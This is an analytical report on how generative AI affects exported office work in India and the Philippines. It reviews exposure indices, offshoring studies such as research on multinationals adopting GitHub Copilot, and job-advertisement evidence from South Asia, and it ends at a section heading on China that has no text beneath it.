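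The World Bank's 4.5 percent is the most useful of these totals for exported office work, because it covers generative AI and separates automation from augmentation. But it averages over farmers, drivers and street traders in dozens of countries, so it doesn't measure how exposed a call centre is.

### Who is online already

A shop assistant without an internet connection can't use a chatbot to manage stock or answer customers. Gmyrek and colleagues therefore checked how many exposed workers have internet access, using data for 49 countries with 43 percent of the world's jobs.

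Of the 441.8 million jobs in these countries counted as ones generative AI could augment, 66.9 million, or 15 percent, were held by workers who were offline. The offline share is far higher in the poorest countries. Nearly all shop assistants in Poland have internet access, but only 4.3 percent of those in Guinea-Bissau do. In Mali, 12 percent of workers have jobs exposed to generative AI in any way, but only a tenth of those workers are online, which leaves about 1.2 percent of the workforce able to use AI at work.

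Workers whose jobs could be automated are much more likely to have internet access. Even in low-income countries, 72 percent of college graduates in such jobs have it. Gmyrek and colleagues conclude that AI may disrupt poor countries before it benefits them much. They also warn of a "white-collar bypass", in which AI does the office work that would otherwise have provided good jobs as these countries grew richer.

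The argument is plausible, but its precise numbers rest on limited data. The surveys asked about internet access at home or about personal use of devices, so a clerk who goes online only at the office could count as offline. For 18 countries, including India, the researchers had no direct data on access and used a statistical model to predict it. The model was right 83 percent of the time in countries where they could check. This part of the study did not include the Philippines.

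A worker's own internet connection also matters more for augmentation than for automation, because AI can replace a worker who has no internet access as long as the employer or client has it. Exported office work arrives over the internet, so the people who do it in Bengaluru and Manila are well placed to use AI tools and equally easy to replace with them. The digital divide that Gmyrek and colleagues describe mainly affects other workers in India and the Philippines.

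### The same job title in a poorer country

Most exposure indices score an accountant in Accra as if she did the same tasks as an accountant in Warsaw or Chicago. Demombynes and colleagues think this exaggerates exposure in poorer countries, because the American version of a job probably involves more sophisticated work. In their data, for example, nearly half of American agricultural workers are managers, while the largest group in low-income countries is subsistence farmers.

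To test the assumption, Gmyrek and colleagues used skills surveys from 46 countries that asked people what they do at work. Within the same broad occupations, workers in poorer countries used computers less and did fewer analytical tasks, such as reading reports or solving unfamiliar problems. When they recalculated exposure from what people reported doing, Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka fell sharply in the ranking, while Japan and Singapore rose.

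The correction may be too large. Most of the data for developing countries come from surveys done in cities between 2012 and 2016, and office workers there have probably started using computers more since then. So many people skipped questions in these surveys that the researchers estimated the other tasks from how much each person used a computer.

*Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) dropped the assumption altogether. It used a large language model to assess 18,797 tasks from the American database separately for each of 124 economies. A task counted as exposed if the technology available today could feasibly take over a meaningful part of the work, given local conditions such as machinery, digital records and connected computer systems. The share of exposed tasks ranged from 3.3 percent in South Sudan to 61.6 percent in China. In low-income countries, 43.2 percent of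 all tasks counted as exposed by American standards but not by local ones, compared with only 6.7 percent in high-income countries.

These percentages can't be compared with the ILO's, because they are shares of tasks and cover every kind of automation, from robots to simple rule-based software. In low-income countries, rule-based software accounts for more than half of the exposed tasks, and AI is central to only about 35 percent of them.

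Garg and colleagues also found that, in every country, there are more tasks in which technology would only replace labour than tasks in which it would only assist. This seems to contradict the World Bank, which found more jobs open to augmentation than to automation. The wider range of technologies they studied explains only part of the difference, since the AI-related tasks in low- and middle-income countries also lean towards replacement. Much of the rest probably comes from counting tasks instead of jobs. If AI could take over three of a shop manager's ten tasks, *Global Automation Atlas* would record three replaced tasks, while the ILO's index might record one job open to augmentation. In around half of the exposed tasks, technology could also either replace labour or assist it.

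A language model's estimates of working conditions in 124 economies may not be reliable, so Garg and colleagues compared them with data on what companies do. In 11 of 12 countries, their local scores predicted the sophistication of companies' technology better than fixed scores did. In European data, adding local scores for AI improved predictions of which companies use AI in 19 of 23 countries. These results support the idea that exposure varies with local conditions, but they don't show that the model can distinguish between AI replacing workers and AI assisting them.

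For exported office work, though, local conditions may be a poor guide to AI exposure. A clerk in a district office in Ghana may work mostly on paper, which protects the job from AI for now. A medical coder in Manila works from an American hospital's digital charts, and the hospital decides whether to use AI instead. Exposure scores based on American tasks are probably too high for the clerk and about right for the coder. Lowering both scores to reflect national conditions would make the export sector look safer than it is.

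### What the scores leave out

None of the three main indices accounts for cost. They score an offshore support worker the same as one who does identical work for a local retailer at a much lower cost. The totals are therefore probably too high as a guide to what companies in poor countries will automate soon, since most workers there earn little and serve local customers.

The scores also become outdated as AI improves. Eloundou and colleagues told their raters what the AI of the time could do, such as summarizing a document of medium length. The ILO's scores date from 2025, and AI agents, which handle multi-step tasks, have improved a great deal since then. Scoring tasks one at a time also misses an agent's main advantage, which is that it can look up an account, correct a bill and write to the customer without handing the work back to a person between steps. The ILO calls its totals an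 upper limit on the jobs that AI could affect, but that limit applies only to the AI its raters had in mind.

Averaging across tasks can also overstate how much of a job AI can do, because one task that AI does badly can hold up the rest, as reviewing and testing did for the programmers in Demirer and colleagues' study.

Task lists describe jobs as they were when the lists were written. The international classification of occupations dates from 2008 and omits any new tasks that AI creates, so an exposure index can capture the displacement effect but not the reinstatement effect. Countries also often publish employment only for broad groups of occupations, one of which includes both lawyers and musicians.

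A country can also depend on jobs that its own statistics don't cover. Murugan and colleagues looked at remittances, the money people working abroad send home. Tajikistan's own job mix gives it an exposure of 0.222, lower than in about four-fifths of the countries they measured. But remittances equal nearly half of its GDP, and most come from Russia, where exposure is 0.298. Counting that income raises Tajikistan's exposure to 0.300. An Indian town that depends on spending by software workers in Bengaluru is in a similar position, though no index yet measures that kind of dependence.

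These faults bias the totals in different directions. Using American and Polish task lists and ignoring cost make exposure look too high for most workers in poor countries. Using old scores makes it look too low for anyone whose work consists of documents, code and conversations on a screen, including nearly everyone in the export sector.

### Two scenarios for 2035

The World Bank estimates that about 25 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries could be exposed to AI by 2035, or more than 50 percent if AI spreads to manual work. These figures include jobs open to augmentation, so the comparable total today is about 21 percent (4.5 plus 16.2).

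In the moderate scenario, 2.5 percent of the occupations that AI doesn't yet reach become exposed each year. In the advanced scenario, the rate is 10 percent because breakthroughs in robotics let AI do routine work in factories and on farms. Three-quarters of all occupations are then exposed by 2035. This implies that about 28 percent are exposed today, and the moderate scenario would raise that share to about 44 percent. Yet total exposure in the poorer countries would rise by only about four percentage points, because so many people there work in the occupations that AI would reach last. The gap with high-income countries would widen from 11 to 21 points.

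Both rates are assumptions. The World Bank considers the moderate scenario more likely, but a constant rate of 2.5 percent a year doesn't allow for a sudden improvement in robots. The difference between the two scenarios is mostly a guess about when that improvement will happen.

In a third version, the World Bank keeps the moderate rate of AI progress but assumes that the poorer countries' mix of jobs moves towards that of today's rich countries. Exposure then reaches just over 30 percent instead of 25. The extra exposure comes from people moving into office and professional work, so it would be a sign that these countries were developing in the usual way, and a country that failed to create such jobs could keep its exposure low.

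Which scenario comes true makes little difference to Indian software firms and Philippine call centres, because most of their occupations already count as exposed. Their future depends more on how much of each job AI can do and at what price, and the scenarios model neither.

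## Does AI reduce offshoring or increase it?

An American bank that buys an AI coding tool may send less programming to India, because the tool can do the simplest work. Or it may send more, because the tool helps engineers in Bengaluru understand the bank's systems without asking a colleague in person. One study of the net effect found more offshoring, another found no measurable change and a third found a sharp fall. The studies cover different years and kinds of work, and most of their data come from before AI agents became good at programming.

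### Two arguments that can both be right

Much of the work that companies send abroad is easy to write down as instructions, which also makes it easy to hand to AI. *Will AI upend the offshoring of global knowledge work?* (IESE Business School, 2026) notes that rich countries came to specialise in complex problem-solving while emerging economies took on routine knowledge work, and suggests that this trend may now reverse, depending on how generative AI develops. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) adds that companies may cut hiring abroad more readily than near headquarters, where cuts attract more criticism.

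Richard Baldwin made the best-known case that AI will increase offshoring in *The Globotics Upheaval* (2019). He expected machine translation, better video links and online job platforms to create "telemigrants", people who live in one country and work remotely for an office in another. He also expected software to take over much office work directly, so he was mainly warning office workers in rich countries, who would compete with telemigrants and software at the same time.

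AI translation would help more in countries where accountants and programmers earn a fraction of American pay but don't do business in English, as in much of the developing world. India and the Philippines already have English speakers, so they could lose part of their advantage even if offshoring as a whole grew. Software that softens a caller's accent, which Bjurman Bergman and Wang call a "double-edged sword", poses a similar problem for Philippine call centres.

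AI can also make it easier to work at a distance. Raymond and Dillon point out that offshore engineers often miss the informal knowledge that circulates at headquarters. A coding assistant can explain an unfamiliar program or interpret a specification while colleagues at headquarters are asleep.

The insurer from the earlier example shows how the two effects combine. It needs 100,000 hours of programming a year and saves $50 on each hour it sends to India. But distance adds costs through explanations, delays and misunderstandings. Suppose these costs are spread evenly across the hours, from nothing for a precisely described test to $100 an hour for work that depends on constant conversation. The insurer sends abroad the half of its hours with a distance cost below $50.

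If AI tools cut the cost of distance by a fifth, an hour of work becomes worth offshoring if distance used to add no more than $62.50 to its cost, and India gets 62,500 such hours. But AI may also take over the work that is easiest to describe, which is already done in India.

| | Hours in India | Hours in the United States | India's share of human hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50% |
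| AI makes distance cheaper | 62,500 | 37,500 | 62.5% |
| AI also does the 10,000 easiest hours | 52,500 | 37,500 | 58% |
| AI also does the 25,000 easiest hours | 37,500 | 37,500 | 50% |

Offshoring grows if AI takes over fewer than 12,500 hours and shrinks if it takes over more. The American programmers lose 12,500 hours either way, as Baldwin would expect. The example keeps the total amount of programming fixed. If cheaper software led the insurer to order more, both countries would do better than the table shows.

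### More offshoring before ChatGPT

Stapleton and O'Kane (2021) found that AI adoption increased services offshoring in the years before generative AI. They counted a company as an adopter if it sought machine-learning skills in its job advertisements, a method that Copestake and colleagues later used in India. Nordås and Tang (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Trade and Services Jobs*, also linked exposure to AI with more offshoring of the services that use AI most, though they described their estimates as preliminary.

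Machine-learning systems of that period mostly sorted, predicted and recommended. A bank that wanted one to detect fraud needed people to prepare the data and build software around it, and many of them could be hired in India. No tool could write the software on request. A positive effect on offshoring is therefore plausible for those years, but it is little evidence of what happens when a technology does the offshore worker's own tasks.

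Any comparison between companies that adopt AI and companies that don't must also account for growth, because expanding companies tend to buy new technology early and to buy more services of every kind. Raymond and Dillon found that early adopters of one coding assistant had been hiring more people even before it came out. In a simple comparison of adopters with other companies, AI seemed to raise employment when they measured the number of staff but to lower it when they measured new hires.

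AI can increase trade in services without creating offshore jobs. Sun and Trefler (2023), in *The Impact of AI and Cross-Border Data Regulation on International Trade*, studied 35,575 popular mobile apps from 2015 to 2020. They found that AI raised an app's number of foreign users more than tenfold, and that strong restrictions on moving data across borders halved the effect. Gaining foreign users increases a developer's service exports, but the developer may need no extra staff to serve them, and is as likely to be in California as in Bengaluru.

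*Artificial Intelligence and International Trade in Services* (Bastos and Nayyar, 2026), a background study for the World Bank's report, found no measurable effect of AI on United States trade in services. Because the United States is the largest customer of both India and the Philippines, this is some evidence against a sudden collapse. But trade figures record what customers pay, not how many people do the work. If an Indian supplier used AI to do half of an American bank's project and charged the same price, it would need fewer programmers, but the trade figures would not change.

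Another background study, *The AI Exposure of Export-Linked Jobs* by Kruse and Yu, looks at jobs that depend on exports. Exposure covers both AI replacing workers and AI helping them, so a high score for India's export jobs would be consistent with either Baldwin's argument or the opposite one.

### Fewer contracts for freelancers abroad

The clearest fall in offshoring appears on an online marketplace where companies hire freelancers for small projects. *Automation without Borders* (Betai and Chen, 2026) uses the marketplace's records from January 2022 to December 2024. About 91 percent of the transactions crossed a border. Most buyers were in the United States, Australia and Britain, and most workers were in developing countries, especially South Asia.

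Projects on the marketplace list the skills they need, more than 2,700 in all. Betai and Chen asked one of OpenAI's GPT models to rate how well generative AI could do the tasks behind each skill compared with a person. They asked 100 times per skill and averaged the ratings. Programming, translation and proofreading scored above 9 out of 10, while soldering scored below 3. They then compared how demand for higher- and lower-scoring skills changed after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

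For a skill of average exposure, the number of contracts going to developing countries fell by 34 percent, and the number of buyers fell by about as much. Betai and Chen put the fall in the value of the work at 43 percent in their summary and 53 percent beside their main results. The lower figure fits their estimates better. The higher one seems to be the same effect in log points, a logarithmic scale on which large falls have higher numbers than they do in percentages.

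The 34 percent is measured against a hypothetical skill that AI can't do at all, so it isn't the fall in the marketplace's total business. If some buyers moved their spending from exposed skills to less exposed ones, the figure overstates how much work disappeared.

Freelancers in developed countries saw no such effect, which counts against the idea that ChatGPT simply replaced anyone with an exposed skill. They may do harder work under the same label, since "web development" covers both fixing a broken link and designing an online bank. They are also a minority on the marketplace, so a fall in their work would be harder to detect.

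Buyers who stayed on the marketplace posted fewer jobs but spent more on each. Betai and Chen think these buyers automated their routine tasks and outsourced only the complex ones. This matches the bottom rows of the insurer example, where AI removes the easiest offshore work while the harder work still goes abroad.

### What happened when multinationals bought a coding assistant

Companies that employ their own programmers can't adjust as quickly as someone hiring a freelancer for a week. Raymond and Dillon studied 5,414 multinationals headquartered in the Americas or Europe, which together employ 45 million people and 38 percent of America's programming workforce. In January 2023 Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub began selling these companies GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that suggests code as a programmer types and answers questions about existing code. Dillon works at Microsoft's research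 arm, which helps explain how the researchers could see which companies bought Copilot and when.

To get around the problem of growing companies adopting first, they used the timing of contract reviews. Before a large company can install a new tool, its lawyers, security staff and purchasing department have to approve it. All 5,414 companies already used GitHub to store code, and those same departments met whenever the GitHub contract came up for review. A company with a review in February 2023 therefore tended to adopt Copilot sooner than one with a review in November. GitHub and its customers had scheduled the reviews before Copilot went on sale, so this difference in timing was unrelated to the companies' hiring plans.

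A year after its review, a company was about 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than one still waiting. It was also hiring 7.6 percent fewer technical workers a month. Most companies would have made the same decision about Copilot with or without a review, so the whole difference in hiring should come from the fifth or so that adopted because of it. To find the effect on those companies, Raymond and Dillon divided the change in hiring by the change in adoption. Using quarterly figures:

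−0.073 log points ÷ 0.215 = −0.340 log points, or a 29 percent fall in hiring

The division also increases the uncertainty. The 95 percent interval runs from a fall of 61 percent to a rise of 9 percent, so 29 percent is a rough central estimate. The monthly fall of 7.6 percent, before the division, is less likely to be due to chance, though its interval only just excludes zero.

The evidence is firmer on which jobs companies hired fewer people for. Raymond and Dillon used descriptions of jobs that began before 2023 to estimate how much of each role is coding. The share was 47 percent for software engineers and 7 percent for systems engineers. A year after the review, junior hiring in the more code-heavy roles had fallen by about 16 percent relative to junior hiring in other roles. That gap is more than three times its standard error, a measure of how far an estimate might be off by chance.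 Among companies that adopted because of the review, hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40 percent, while hiring of experienced ones showed no clear change.

Companies became choosier about the experienced engineers they hired. New recruits had about 1.3 more years of experience, and the share with a graduate degree rose by nearly five percentage points. It seems that AI tools can let senior programmers do without junior ones, even though controlled trials have often found that novices gain most from the tools, which would be a reason to hire more novices.

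Departures did not rise noticeably. The average company in the study has 823 technical workers and hires about 18 a month, so a 7.6 percent fall in hiring means roughly 16 fewer hires over a year. That would shrink the technical workforce by 2 percent, too small a change to detect in the study. Graduates applying for their first jobs in 2024 were already competing for fewer places, though someone counting staff or layoffs that year could easily have concluded that Copilot had no effect.

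The method works only if the reviews affected hiring through Copilot and nothing else. If the reviews had prompted general cost-cutting, hiring of accountants should have fallen too, but it didn't. Raymond and Dillon also tested reviews from before Copilot existed and found no significant effect. This check is limited because it follows hiring for only two quarters after each review, and most of the fall after the Copilot-era reviews came in the third and fourth quarters. At two quarters, hiring was about 3 percent lower after the earlier reviews and 5 percent lower after the reviews in which Copilot was on offer.

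Copilot also explains only part of the slump in technical jobs. Average hiring at these companies fell from 55 people a quarter in 2022 to 39 in 2024. Raymond and Dillon attribute between 10 and 51 percent of that fall to Copilot, depending on how far they extend their estimates to companies that would have adopted it anyway. The likely causes of the rest include higher interest rates and a correction after the 2021 hiring boom.

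### Did the hiring move to India?

More than half of the companies employed technical workers in India in 2021 and 2022, so Raymond and Dillon could check whether Copilot changed where companies hired. They estimated how a contract review affected hiring in India and in the company's home country, using 4,509 companies with at least one employee in India.

| Effect four quarters after a review | India | Home country |
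|---|---|---|
| Technical hires (log points) | −0.060 | −0.029 |
| Standard error | 0.189 | 0.054 |
| Plausible range (95 percent) | −35% to +36% | −13% to +8% |
| Companies that hire any technical worker in a typical quarter | 28% | 87% |

Hiring fell by about 6 percent in India and 3 percent at home, according to the central estimates. These estimates don't support a shift towards India, since hiring there should have risen relative to hiring at home if AI had made Indian engineers much more attractive.

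The estimates don't establish a larger fall in India either. The gap between the two is 0.031, about a sixth of the standard error for India alone. If the errors in the two estimates are unrelated, the true change in Indian hiring relative to home could be anything from a fall of 34 percent to a rise of 42 percent. The Indian estimate is imprecise because most of the companies hire no technical staff in India in a typical quarter, which leaves far fewer observations.

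These are also effects of reaching a review, not of adopting Copilot, and only about one company in five adopted Copilot because of its review. If those companies had doubled or halved their hiring in India, the average would have moved by only about 15 percent, well within the margin of error. The test could therefore have missed a large effect in either direction.

Raymond and Dillon write that the estimates, "if anything", suggest a larger slowdown in India. But by another of their measures, the chance that a company hired at least one technical worker after a review rose more in India (2.9 percentage points) than at home (1.6 points). Neither change is statistically distinguishable from zero, so the study doesn't show where hiring fell more.

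Copilot reduced hiring mainly for junior coding jobs, and the Indian software industry grew by hiring large numbers of graduates for that kind of work. This is an indirect reason to expect India to suffer. But Raymond and Dillon did not report Indian hires by seniority, and a multinational's own office in Bengaluru may employ a larger share of senior staff than an IT services firm does.

### Why the studies disagree

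| Study | Work covered | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stapleton and O'Kane | Services that companies offshored | Before generative AI | More offshoring |
| Bastos and Nayyar | American trade in services | Published in 2026 | No measurable effect |
| Betai and Chen | Projects for online freelancers | 2022 to 2024 | 34 percent fewer contracts for developing countries |
| Raymond and Dillon | Multinationals' own technical staff | 2021 to mid-2025 | Less hiring, with no clear difference between India and home |

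Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "less offshoring." In the last row of the insurer example, India loses a quarter of its hours but still does half of all the human work. A researcher who counted contracts would correctly report a steep fall, while one who compared hiring in the two countries would correctly report no shift. The number of jobs matters more to a graduate in Bengaluru than India's share of them, so she could find it harder to get work even if a study finds no shift between countries.

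How quickly AI's effects appear in the data also depends on the work arrangement. A company that discovers ChatGPT can decide not to post its next freelance job. An employer usually waits for people to leave, as the multinationals seem to have done, and an insurer with a multi-year contract may have to wait until it ends. The large fall among freelancers could be an early sign of what will happen to bigger contracts, or it could be limited to small, self-contained projects, which are the easiest to hand to a chatbot.

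The two studies with detailed records from the ChatGPT era do not cover the main business of India's IT industry, which is large contracts between foreign clients and Indian suppliers. Betai and Chen studied freelancers. Raymond and Dillon counted a company's own employees, so if an American bank adopted Copilot and then cut its contract with Tata Consultancy Services or Infosys, the lost jobs would not appear in the bank's hiring. Their sample also excludes Tata and Infosys, because both have headquarters in India. Together with Accenture and Capgemini, these two suppliers employed about 2 million people worldwide in 2024, according to Bjurman Bergman and Wang.

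The multinational study doesn't cover call centres either. A coding assistant can't answer a customer's call, so the 29 percent figure isn't direct evidence about call centres in Manila.

Timing may matter most. The positive result comes from a period when companies needed people to build AI systems, and the negative ones from a period when AI could do some of the work itself. In the insurer example, this change is a move from the second row of the table towards the last. Lower offshoring costs can bring more work to India only until the insurer has sent everything worth sending, while the number of hours of work AI can do keeps growing as the technology improves.

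Raymond and Dillon's data end in June 2025, when Copilot mostly completed lines of code and answered questions. Anthropic started selling its coding agent, Claude Code, to businesses that August, and the rival tool Cursor released a version for large companies in October. Raymond and Dillon think such agents could deepen the fall in hiring or extend it to more senior engineers. But they also think companies that stop training juniors may run short of experienced engineers in a few years and have to start hiring again.

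Evidence up to mid-2025 indicates that generative AI had reduced demand for the offshore work that is easiest to specify. Nobody had yet shown that it was drawing more work abroad. It is still unclear whether AI hurts offshore workers more than their colleagues at headquarters.

### Falling prices for everyone's services

Studies of individual companies can't show what happens when AI makes the same services cheaper worldwide. *AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard Growth Lab paper written mostly by OECD economists, simulates this with a model of trade between 76 economies. In its central scenario, AI spreads about as fast as computers and the internet did and raises annual growth in income per person by 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points over the next decade, depending on the country.

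A country that is slow to adopt AI still gains when it imports services that AI has made cheaper elsewhere. It can also learn how to use AI from the foreign companies it trades with. But if it exports those services, the lower world price cuts what it earns.

Suppose an Indian supplier charges $100 for a piece of software that costs $90 to make, and rivals use AI to push the price down to $80. The supplier still makes a profit of $8 if its costs also fall by 20 percent, to $72, but it loses $5.50 on every sale if they fall by only 5 percent, to $85.50. It has to adopt AI to keep the contract, even if that means doing the work with fewer people.

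Filippucci and colleagues likewise conclude that, for whole countries, cheap imports bring moderate gains, but exporters in the most exposed industries need strong AI adoption at home to stay competitive. The paper covers G20 economies, including India, in detail, but its results for countries outside the OECD and the G20, such as the Philippines, are only rough. Because the model assumes that AI leaves the share of people in work unchanged, it can't estimate how many Indian programmers would still have jobs, though it can estimate how much richer India might become through trade in AI-assisted services.

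## What do job advertisements show so far?

Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, job advertisements in South Asia for the office work that AI can most easily replace have declined relative to advertisements for other jobs. Evidence from China is similar. Across developing countries, however, the average effect is too small to distinguish from zero.

Job advertisements are useful because they appear online every day, while labour surveys can take a year or more to come out. They also show a hiring freeze before it has much effect on the number of people employed. But interest rates rose and the pandemic hiring boom ended at about the time ChatGPT came out, so it is hard to tell from the studies how much of the change in advertisements is due to AI.

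### Comparing jobs before and after ChatGPT

Suppose a job site carried 1,000 adverts a month for call-centre agents and 1,000 for machine operators in 2022. Two years later, it carried 900 for agents and 1,200 for operators. Adverts for agents fell by 10 percent. But if they would otherwise have grown as fast as those for operators, there would have been 1,200, so the shortfall is 25 percent. Economists call this comparison difference-in-differences.

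The studies apply the same idea to hundreds of occupations at once, using exposure scores in place of two hand-picked jobs. The World Bank's *South Asia Development Update* (2025) uses this equation, simplified here:

log(listings) = occupation effect + month effect + β × exposure × after

"After" is 1 from ChatGPT's release onward and 0 before. The occupation effect accounts for some jobs always having more adverts than others. The month effect removes anything that raises or lowers all adverts by the same proportion in a given month. β is the extra change in the more exposed occupations. If β were −0.20, an occupation one standard deviation more exposed than another would have about 18 percent fewer adverts than if adverts for both had changed by the same proportion.

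β measures AI's effect only if exposed and less exposed jobs would have grown at the same rate without ChatGPT. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether the two groups grew at similar rates before November 2022. Even if they did, another shock after that date could still have made their growth differ.

The comparison also assumes that AI doesn't change hiring for the less exposed jobs. Suppose a company cuts its adverts for programmers from 100 to 90 and spends the savings on electricians, whose adverts rise from 100 to 110. Adverts for programmers have fallen 18 percent relative to those for electricians, but the company is advertising as many jobs as before.

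### Interest rates and the end of pandemic hiring

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic were also starting to cut back. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites research by Iscenko and Millet, which found that the jobs most exposed to AI are concentrated in industries sensitive to interest rates, such as information, finance and professional services. Adverts for these jobs began to fall before ChatGPT's release, around the time rates started rising.

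The month effect can't solve this problem because higher interest rates hurt software more than, say, farming. The difference ends up in β and looks like an effect of AI. Estimates for India could have the same error, since American clients buy about half of India's software exports and cut their orders when interest rates rise.

The World Bank rightly calls ChatGPT's release "a clearly exogenous shock", meaning that hiring trends in South Asia did not cause it. But other shocks in the same months may also have affected hiring. Raymond and Dillon, for example, could attribute only part of the multinationals' hiring slump to Copilot.

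In *Labor Demand in the Age of Generative AI*, Liu, Wang and Yu (2025) used 285 million American job adverts to make a narrower comparison, between occupations with similar exposure to AI but different chances that AI would replace the worker. Both groups are largely office jobs, so a slump in office hiring should affect them more equally. The comparison can still be misleading if the replaceable jobs are mostly in technology companies and the others are in schools and law firms, which depend less on cheap credit.

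### A clear fall in rich countries and a faint one elsewhere

The same three economists worked with Jingyun Huang on *Who Takes the Hit?* (2026), a background study for the World Bank's *World Development Report*. It covers 84 economies, half of them high-income, from 2021 to 2025. According to the World Bank, the study found that adverts for jobs in which AI can more easily replace workers fell clearly in high-income countries after ChatGPT came out. In the other 42 economies, the fall was much smaller and statistically insignificant.

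The World Bank's main explanation is that companies in poorer countries have been slower to adopt AI. By April 2025, ChatGPT had reached nearly a quarter of internet users in rich countries, compared with 4.7 percent in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7 percent in the poorest countries. Low wages would have a similar effect because they make AI less worth buying.

Interest rates are another possible explanation. If they caused a slump in technology hiring, and that slump caused part of the fall in job advertisements in rich countries, then countries with few technology jobs would have had a smaller fall even if AI had no effect anywhere.

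An insignificant result also doesn't show that nothing happened. Suppose adverts for replaceable jobs fell by 20 percent in two of the 42 economies and stayed flat in the other 40. If each economy counted equally, the average fall would be about 1 percent, which would be hard to tell from zero. India and the Philippines could be two such countries, since a far larger share of their office work is for foreign clients than is usual at their income level. The World Bank warns that losses may be concentrated in particular industries and that its data do not fully represent low- and middle-income countries.

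Adverts for new kinds of work are also scarcer in poorer countries. According to the World Bank, employers in rich countries asked for AI skills more than five times as often, relative to the number of jobs, as employers in middle-income countries in the first half of 2025. *New Skills and AI Are Reshaping the Future of Work* (Georgieva, 2026) counts new skills of every kind and finds that about one in ten adverts in advanced economies includes at least one, compared with one in twenty in emerging markets. A small displacement effect therefore doesn't mean that developing countries are faring better.

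### South Asia: fewer adverts for replaceable office jobs

The *South Asia Development Update* comes closer to the work that India exports. It uses 28 million adverts from August 2020 to early 2025, collected by the labour-market data company Lightcast. Almost all are for jobs in cities, most are in India, and they lean heavily towards skilled office work.

The World Bank combined Felten's exposure index with a complementarity index, which estimates how much a job will still need a person even when AI can do many of its tasks. Lawyers, teachers and architects score high on both indexes, while call-centre agents, software developers and accountants score high on exposure but low on complementarity. By these measures, about 7 percent of South Asian jobs are highly exposed and easy to replace, and another 15 percent are highly exposed but still need a person.

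The World Bank estimates that monthly listings for the office jobs most exposed to AI and least complementary to it fell by about 20 percent relative to listings for less exposed jobs. Listings for these jobs still grew by 41 percent on average, while listings for the least exposed jobs grew by 96 percent. If they had grown at the same rate, there would have been about 39 percent more of them. This comparison is cruder than the World Bank's estimate, which allows for differences between occupations and months.

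| Jobs | Change in listings after ChatGPT, relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|
| Call-centre agents, compared with machine operators | 24 percent lower |
| Jobs requiring only secondary education, across the middle half of the exposure range | 24 percent lower |
| Entry-level jobs as exposed as software development, compared with those as exposed as an electrician's | 21 percent slower growth |
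| Business services occupations, compared with others | 35 percent slower growth |
| Jobs requiring a degree, or more than five years' experience | No change linked to exposure |

The business services row is the most relevant to exported office work because it covers the back-office, IT and software occupations typical of firms that serve foreign companies. Advertised pay in these occupations also fell by 8 percent relative to other jobs, though only 16 percent of the adverts give a salary. Meanwhile, India's exports of technology services kept growing quickly. One would expect this if AI helped each worker produce more and firms therefore hired fewer people, but the adverts can't prove that this happened.

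Between January 2023 and March 2025, the share of adverts asking for AI skills rose from 2.9 to 6.5 percent, and those jobs offered 28 percent more pay than otherwise similar ones. In business services the share reached 12 percent, but the sector's hiring still fell behind that of other jobs, even with these adverts included.

The complementary jobs provide the best evidence that AI caused some of the fall. Lawyers and architects are highly exposed too, but their adverts kept pace with those for less exposed jobs. A general slump in office hiring should have affected them as well. But a slump limited to the technology industry, like the one America had in 2022 and 2023, might not have.

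Another reason for doubt is that listings for manual work, the least exposed to AI, roughly quadrupled between 2020 and 2025, while the number of manual jobs certainly did not. Part of the increase was recovery from the pandemic, and part was probably employers moving their hiring of drivers and machine operators online. As manual jobs move onto job sites, office jobs become a smaller share of listings even if companies hire just as many office workers as before.

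The World Bank found that the gap widened as soon as ChatGPT came out, whereas a gradual move online would have widened it slowly. But the speed also casts doubt on AI as the cause. The first version of ChatGPT couldn't answer a phone or look up a customer's account, and few Indian employers could have reorganised their work around it within weeks. Some may have paused hiring because they expected AI to improve, but a fall in orders from American clients would fit the timing at least as well.

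The results by education are also hard to reconcile with those by occupation. Software development is among the jobs with the largest cutbacks, and most Indian developers are graduates, yet adverts that require a degree did not fall more where exposure to AI was higher. The losses may have been heaviest in call centres and data entry, where an employer may ask only for secondary school and good English. If so, the estimate of 20 percent is a better guide to those jobs than to programming.

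### Why 20 percent and 1.6 percent can both be right

The *World Development Report*'s figure for the same region looks much smaller. It finds that ChatGPT's release reduced job postings by 1.6 percent, based on 196,202 South Asian firms that were already hiring before the release.

The 20 percent figure is for particular occupations, while the 1.6 percent figure is for whole firms, most of which advertise many kinds of job. For the firm figure, the World Bank estimated how much a firm's postings changed when its exposure was higher by the interquartile range, which is the gap in exposure between a firm a quarter of the way up the ranking and one three-quarters of the way up.

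Suppose two firms each post 1,000 adverts a year. The less exposed firm posts 100 of them for replaceable office jobs, and the more exposed firm posts 180. If both firms cut their adverts for those jobs by 20 percent and nothing else changes, their totals drop to 980 and 964, which leaves the more exposed firm's total 1.6 percent below the other's.

The advert numbers in this example are invented, but any firm that hires cleaners, drivers and managers as well as clerks will dilute the effect in the same way. The firm-level estimate also seems to use Felten's index without the adjustment for complementarity, so a law firm would count as highly exposed even if it kept hiring lawyers. A company that stops advertising for clerks may advertise for AI engineers instead, which would leave its total number of adverts unchanged.

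The 20 percent figure matters more to a graduate who wants a job in a call centre. The 1.6 percent figure better reflects how much a typical employer has changed its hiring, but it measures the gap between more and less exposed firms, not the total number of adverts lost.

The World Bank also grouped the firms by their links abroad. The slowdown was largest at the South Asian offices of foreign multinationals and smallest at local firms with no foreign customers. South Asian suppliers with customers abroad, including India's IT services companies, seem to fall in between. The World Bank gives no figures for the three groups.

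This order fits the argument that what foreign clients pay puts exported jobs at risk before local ones. The World Bank gives two other reasons: multinationals can easily move automated tasks between countries, and local firms have been slower to adopt AI.

But a multinational with an office in Bengaluru may have frozen hiring everywhere when interest rates rose. Exposed foreign-owned offices would then have cut back more than exposed local firms, even without AI. The results show that foreign links made the slowdown worse, but not whether AI or the American slump was the cause.

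### China, where interest rates were falling

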